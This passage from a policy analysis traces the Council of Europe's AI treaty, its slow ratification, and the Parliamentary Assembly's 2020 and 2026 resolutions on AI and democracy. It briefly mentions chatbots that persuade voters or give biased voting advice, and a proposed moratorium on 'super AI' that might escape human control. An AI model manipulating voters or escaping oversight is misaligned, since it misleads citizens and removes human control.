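A state that picks the second option has even more freedom. The explanatory report says that its measures may be administrative or voluntary, and elsewhere mentions "industry agreements to facilitate self-regulation". A government might therefore persuade political consultants to sign a code of conduct. It would have to show that the code addressed the risks, report on it to the other parties within two years and keep to its existing human rights obligations. But a voluntary code is the kind of tool the Assembly had rejected in 2020.

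This choice matters less in the European Union. The European Commission proposed that the EU declare it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors through its AI Act and other EU law. The Commission also pointed to the EU's 2024 regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, which deals with campaigns like this one far more directly than the treaty.

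### The Assembly's opinion and the critics

The Committee of Ministers sent the draft to the Assembly on 20 March 2024 and asked for an opinion as soon as possible. The Assembly adopted Opinion 303 (2024) on 18 April, by 66 votes to none according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*. This time the Assembly itself voted, in an ordinary sitting.

Members welcomed what would be the first international treaty on AI. They liked its potential global reach and that it would protect democracy and the rule of law as well as human rights. They were satisfied that it reflected most of their five principles, though they would have preferred privacy and equality to be written as individual rights. They also thought the drafters had missed a chance to promote the democratic benefits of AI.

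They most regretted the treaty's treatment of companies, which they called "a significant loophole". They argued that it conflicted with CAHAI's position and with the European Court of Human Rights' case law, under which states must protect people against abuses by private actors. Council of Europe members have that duty whatever they declare under Article 3, so the loophole is narrower for them than for non-European parties, which are not subject to the court. The Assembly called on all member states to apply the treaty to private actors in full.

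It also proposed eleven amendments. Among other things, members wanted to add "free and fair elections" to Article 5, let states restrict the treaty for national security or defence only where necessary, and give oversight bodies investigative powers. They also wanted national parliaments and the Assembly itself to have a role in reviewing how states carry out the treaty. None of the eleven amendments appears in the adopted text, which is almost identical to the draft in the Committee of Ministers' request for an opinion (2024). One small change that the Assembly had not asked for did strengthen the treaty. The drafters removed "should" from the list of what risk management involves, which turned the items into duties.

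No amendment dealt with the Assembly's main complaint, which concerned private companies. Ævarsdóttir explained that reopening the compromise was unrealistic because it had been so difficult to reach.

Others had made similar criticisms in March. Her report quotes the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, who feared that the draft's general and "largely declarative" provisions would lead states to apply the treaty differently. The Supervisor also objected that the draft did not ban any use of AI. In an open letter, civil society organisations said that leaving out the private sector would give companies "a blank check", and rejected blanket exemptions for security and defence. The network of national human rights institutions criticised phrases like "seek to ensure" and "where appropriate", which make a duty harder to enforce.

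Jan Kleijssen, by then a former Council of Europe official, was also disappointed. His conversation with the Assembly's political affairs committee had prompted the 2020 report. He said the draft fell short of the high expectations raised by CAHAI's final report. But he thought the Conference of the Parties could still develop the treaty, as similar committees had done for the conventions on cybercrime and data protection.

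The negotiators compromised because they wanted countries with very different legal systems to join. The December 2023 draft still had an option that covered public and private actors equally, which Ævarsdóttir supported. Some states, which she does not name, would not accept it. Campaigners evidently suspected the United States. In a letter to Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, they argued that the country could seek exceptions for itself and need not "ask every other nation at the table to sacrifice safeguards".

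Wide membership is a good reason for flexibility, because 27 of the 46 member states already had the EU's AI Act and stood to gain relatively little from a purely European treaty. But shortly before the last meeting, the negotiators considered another way to provide that flexibility, a clause that would have covered companies by default and let a state opt out under strict conditions. Ævarsdóttir would have accepted this clause, which would have kept reluctant states in the treaty while making full coverage the norm. The adopted text instead treats the two options as equally valid. The drafters say they expect states that choose the looser option to change their approach over time, but the treaty sets no deadline for this.

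### How much the 2020 texts influenced the treaty

The drafters certainly knew the Assembly's texts. The explanatory report lists the international documents they "took into account", and a footnote names Resolution 2341 and Recommendation 2181 first among the Assembly's. The same list includes the OECD's and UNESCO's recommendations on AI, the G7's principles and the EU's AI Act. When the Committee of Ministers sent the draft to the Assembly, the Committee's secretary also thanked members for their "initiatives and constructive role", though thanks in a covering letter are likely to be a courtesy.

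CAHAI cited Bergamini's report even earlier, in the *Feasibility Study*, to support the statement that AI systems are "substantially transforming individual lives". This is nearly the wording of the resolution's first paragraph, so the Assembly's language reached the committee within two months. But the statement is an introductory remark about the importance of AI, and its footnote cites all seven of the Assembly's AI reports.

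None of these citations links a specific article of the treaty to a specific demand. The order of events is also weak evidence that the Assembly influenced the treaty, because the ministers had set up CAHAI a year before the Assembly voted, and its mandate already covered democracy. The Hamburg decisions, as quoted in the ministers' reply, refer to CAHAI's work but not to the Assembly's.

The treaty's content also gives little evidence that Resolution 2341 influenced it. It contains the five principles, but so did most ethics guidelines of the time, so the drafters could have taken them from many other sources. They took the definition of AI from the OECD. The resolution's more distinctive demands would be better evidence, but the treaty omits most of them: safeguards against concentrated company power, an explicit rule on political targeting, and duties to use AI for more direct and accountable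 government.

Article 5 is the part of the treaty most likely to reflect the Assembly's work, since Bergamini's whole report was about democracy. Yet its reference to people's ability to form opinions freely is closer to a concern raised in the ministers' own declaration of February 2019. That declaration came two months before the motion that led to Bergamini's report, and the drafters listed it first among their sources. The Assembly probably helped to keep democracy on the agenda and gave some parliamentary support to governments that wanted a binding treaty, but there is no good evidence that the treaty would have read differently without the 2020 texts.

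## The treaty's progress and the Assembly's second resolution, 2024 to 2026

In early December 2026, more than two years after the ceremony in Vilnius, the Framework Convention was not yet in force. Article 30 requires five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states, and the treaty takes effect on the first day of the month following a further three-month period. It had two ratifications. The European Union ratified on 15 May, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), and the Council of Europe recorded a ratification by Bosnia and Herzegovina on 28 October. Only Bosnia and Herzegovina's counts towards the three, because the EU is not a member state. The treaty could take effect on 1 April 2027 at the earliest, if three more signatories, including at least two member states, ratified before the end of the year.

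Signatures have come faster. Ten parties signed on the first day, including the United Kingdom, Israel, the United States and the EU, according to ArtDependence's *Council of Europe opens first ever Global Treaty on AI for Signature* (2024). Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026. The Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, lists the 21 as fifteen member states, the EU and five non-member states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay). Mexico took part in the negotiations but has not signed.

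None of the EU's 27 members is on the list because the EU's governments agreed, in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), that only the Union should become a party, since the treaty largely overlaps with EU law. The three ratifications must therefore come from the other 19 members of the Council of Europe, four of which (Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye) have not signed. When the Assembly urged member states in June 2026 to sign and ratify so that the treaty could enter into force, fewer than half of the member states could do so.

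A willing government can still be slow to ratify. The Swiss government decided in February 2025 to ratify the treaty and signed it the next month. It is still drafting a law on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment, and will open a consultation on it in spring 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications. A country that considers its existing laws sufficient could ratify much faster.

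Some signatories have already declared how they will treat private companies under the treaty, an area where the Assembly found a "loophole" in 2024. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies in full. In May 2025, Ukraine chose the looser option of "other appropriate measures", which the Assembly had asked all member states not to use.

### The EU joins on its own terms

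The European Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions. The vote was on the treaty's "conclusion", the step by which the Union agrees to be bound, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026). Several reports, including European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describe it as consent to the EU's signature, but the EU had already signed in September 2024. EU governments approved the conclusion on 21 April, and the EU ratified the treaty three weeks later at a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău.

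Ratification will probably change little inside the EU. Its governments decided to implement the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and other EU law, and the EU's declaration on private companies relies on the same legislation. They also told the European Commission not to discuss or take a position on national security at the Conference of the Parties, the treaty's supervisory meeting. The Assembly tried to narrow the treaty's national security exemption in 2024, and if other parties raise the issue again, the Commission will not be able to discuss it on the EU's behalf.

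The EU wants 27 votes in the conference, one for each of its member states. If all 21 signatories ratified the treaty and the other 20 had one vote each, the EU would hold 27 of the 47 votes, a majority. The parties have to adopt their rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force, so any of them could block the EU's plan. If the EU doesn't get its 27 votes, the Commission should propose that the member states join the treaty alongside the EU.

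### Guidance while the treaty waits

In November 2024 the Council of Europe's CAI adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing how an AI system may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments and companies can use it without waiting for the treaty.

The user first examines what the system is for, how its developers built it, where it will run, and whether AI is a suitable answer to the problem at all. The user then consults the people whom the system may affect, judges how serious, widespread, reversible and likely each harm is, and draws up a plan to prevent, reduce or remedy it. For example, a city that wanted to rank applicants for social housing by algorithm would have to hear from applicants before deciding how much a wrong ranking could hurt them. The user repeats the assessment as the system or its surroundings change.

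HUDERIA is not legally binding, and parties to the treaty can meet their duty to assess risks in other ways. It comes close to the human rights impact assessment that Bergamini wanted in 2020. However, she also wanted an independent body to evaluate the risks, and HUDERIA leaves that evaluation to whoever uses it. In 2026 the Assembly asked states to adopt the method and suggested involving national human rights institutions, which would give at least one outside body a role in the assessment.

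On 1 January 2026 the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) took over CAI's work. Supervising the treaty is the job of the Conference of the Parties, not CDNET. The Conference cannot begin until the treaty is in force, so nobody yet reviews what the signatories do.

Other parts of the organisation have taken up subjects that the treaty's drafters left out. In April 2026 the Committee of Ministers recommended more transparency and oversight of how online platforms design their algorithms and manage risks to democratic processes. The Assembly had asked for much the same in paragraph 16 of its 2020 resolution, but had also said that non-binding guidance of this kind was insufficient. A committee of experts has gone further on foreign interference, and in May it presented the ministers with a feasibility study on a possible legal instrument. CAHAI's work on AI,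 which started in 2019, also began with a feasibility study. If governments negotiate an instrument on foreign interference, it could address election interference far more directly than Article 5 of the AI treaty does.

### The second Bergamini report

The Assembly sent the subject back to its political affairs committee in June 2024, and Bergamini again became rapporteur. The committee held three hearings in 2025, and four of the six witnesses worked for AI companies. In March it heard Daniel Innerarity, who holds a chair in AI and democracy at the European University Institute. In June it heard Courtney Bowman of Palantir, an American data analysis company, Audrey Herblin-Stoop of the French AI developer Mistral AI, and Julie Lavet and Ben Nimmo of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In December it heard Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who had represented non-governmental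 organisations at CAI.

The committee approved the draft resolution unanimously on 20 May 2026. On 24 June, the Assembly debated it over two sittings and adopted it as Resolution 2662. The text is in the Assembly's *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (2026).

Members added three paragraphs to the committee's draft and made no other changes. In paragraph 17.15 they asked states to prevent a "protection gap" between the rules for AI and the rules for online platforms. This is a practical problem because social networks and search engines now include generative AI, and many people use chatbots as search engines. A false statement about a candidate might fall under one set of rules if a user posts it and another if a chatbot produces it. In paragraph 18.4 members asked the treaty's signatories to co-ordinate how they implement it. In paragraph 19.5 they strengthened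 the passages on European technology by asking member states to avoid depending on "foreign or private providers" and to secure access for smaller countries, public-interest research and small businesses.

### What changed since 2020

Manipulation is still the main concern in *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (Bergamini, 2026). The report describes profiling, targeted messages and echo chambers almost as Bergamini did in 2020, but it adds deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) and chatbots. The emphasis on foreign governments is also new. Her main example in 2020 was the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica, while the 2026 report concentrates on Russian disinformation networks, which flood the internet with false stories and so also contaminate the data that developers use to train chatbots.

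Her evidence is better than it was, although it does not always fit her new concerns. The most serious case is the Romanian presidential election of November 2024. The Constitutional Court annulled the first round over digital manipulation, mainly on TikTok, whereas no court had annulled a vote over Cambridge Analytica. But the French government report she cites is about manipulated algorithms and the use of influencers, so it supports her old worry about what platforms promote more than her new one about deepfakes.

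She cites a study in Canada and the United States that found chatbots could persuade people to change how they intended to vote. She also reports that the Dutch data protection authority warned, shortly before the October 2025 election, that chatbots gave unreliable and clearly biased voting advice. Neither source shows that chatbots have changed the result of an election.

To counter deepfakes, the Assembly suggested that states make fact-checking, debunking and watermarking (marking AI-generated content so that people can recognise it) mandatory on social media. This is more forceful than anything it proposed in 2020. Unlike watermarking, fact-checking requires judgements about what is true, so making it mandatory revives the tension over censorship in the 2020 resolution.

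The Assembly has become more specific about corporate power. In 2020 it asked for safeguards against the concentration of data and power, without naming any. In 2026 it asked states to prevent oligopolies through antitrust law, hold developers and platforms accountable for harm, and give victims accessible means of redress. Governments can do this through their own laws, which makes sense given that the treaty has no provision on concentrated power.

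Bergamini still thinks that self-regulation "does not seem to be sufficient", but Resolution 2662 does not include this judgement. She reached the point by asking ChatGPT whether it was a threat to democracy. The reply mentioned "ethical guidelines", and she asked who decides that these are ethical and who checks that the company follows them. These are fair questions, but she had a stronger case in 2020, when she could point to Google's short-lived ethics board. Resolution 2662 also omits the Assembly's complaint about the treaty's loophole for private companies, even though Ukraine had used the loophole by then.

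### Innovation, defence and "super AI"

The Assembly wrote mostly about controlling AI in 2020, but by 2026 it also wanted Europe to build it. Members said Europe should not "restrict itself to a regulatory role" while the most advanced work happens in the United States and China. They asked member states to invest in data centres, chips and research, to create shared European sandboxes for testing new tools under supervision, and to encourage "greater tolerance of controlled risk-taking".

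They also wanted states to eliminate "barriers to innovation", though it is not obvious which ones they meant. Bergamini argues that Europe is held back by fragmented capital markets, the lack of a single digital market, harsh bankruptcy laws and aversion to risk, rather than by regulation. On her reading, a government could remove the barriers without changing its AI rules. But paragraph 19.4 also recommends "streamlining the regulatory framework", so a government that wanted weaker rules could cite the same resolution.

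Members asked states for a "comprehensive reflection" on whether to regulate all new AI technologies, including those for national security and defence. This goes further than Resolution 2341, but a government could comply by discussing the question without regulating anything.

In 2020 the Assembly wanted an oversight body as part of the binding instrument. In 2026 it asked states worldwide to consider a multilateral body dedicated to overseeing AI, which could set standards and a regulatory framework and co-ordinate existing initiatives. There are many such initiatives, including a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance at the United Nations. The Assembly did not say whether the new body should belong to the UN, or whether it could inspect a company or stop a project.

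In paragraph 17.14, the Assembly made a new request: that states "consider" red lines for certain technologies and a moratorium on "super AI", meaning a system that would surpass human abilities and might become conscious and escape human control. Bergamini drew on two public appeals from 2025. The AI Red Lines Initiative called on governments to reach an enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026. The Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and strong public support for it. The Assembly's request is much weaker. It set no deadline and did not specify which technologies the red lines should cover or what would end the moratorium. Regulators would also have trouble applying the definition of super AI, since there is no agreed test for consciousness.

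Bergamini treats super AI as a distant possibility because she still classifies all current AI as "narrow", as she did in 2020. That label is wrong for today's general-purpose models, as her own evidence suggests. She mentions people turning to AI tools for voting advice, schoolwork and even romance, and a single chatbot can handle all three. She also cites Stanford University's *The AI Index 2026 Annual Report* for the finding that AI is outgrowing the tests designed to measure it. A government that believed her classification would see little urgency in paragraph 17.14.

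### No recommendation to the ministers

Bergamini's 2026 report contained a draft resolution but, unlike in 2020, no recommendation. The Committee of Ministers therefore does not owe the Assembly a formal reply like the thin one it gave in July 2021.

This makes little difference to ratification, because each state decides for itself whether to ratify. It matters more for demands that governments would have to pursue together. For instance, only the Committee of Ministers could ask CDNET to study rules for defence uses or draft a stronger text on private companies, and the Assembly did not ask the Committee to do so. Assembly members can still follow up at home, since they all sit in national parliaments. The resolution encourages those parliaments to set up permanent committees on AI, which could question ministers about why their country has not ratified.
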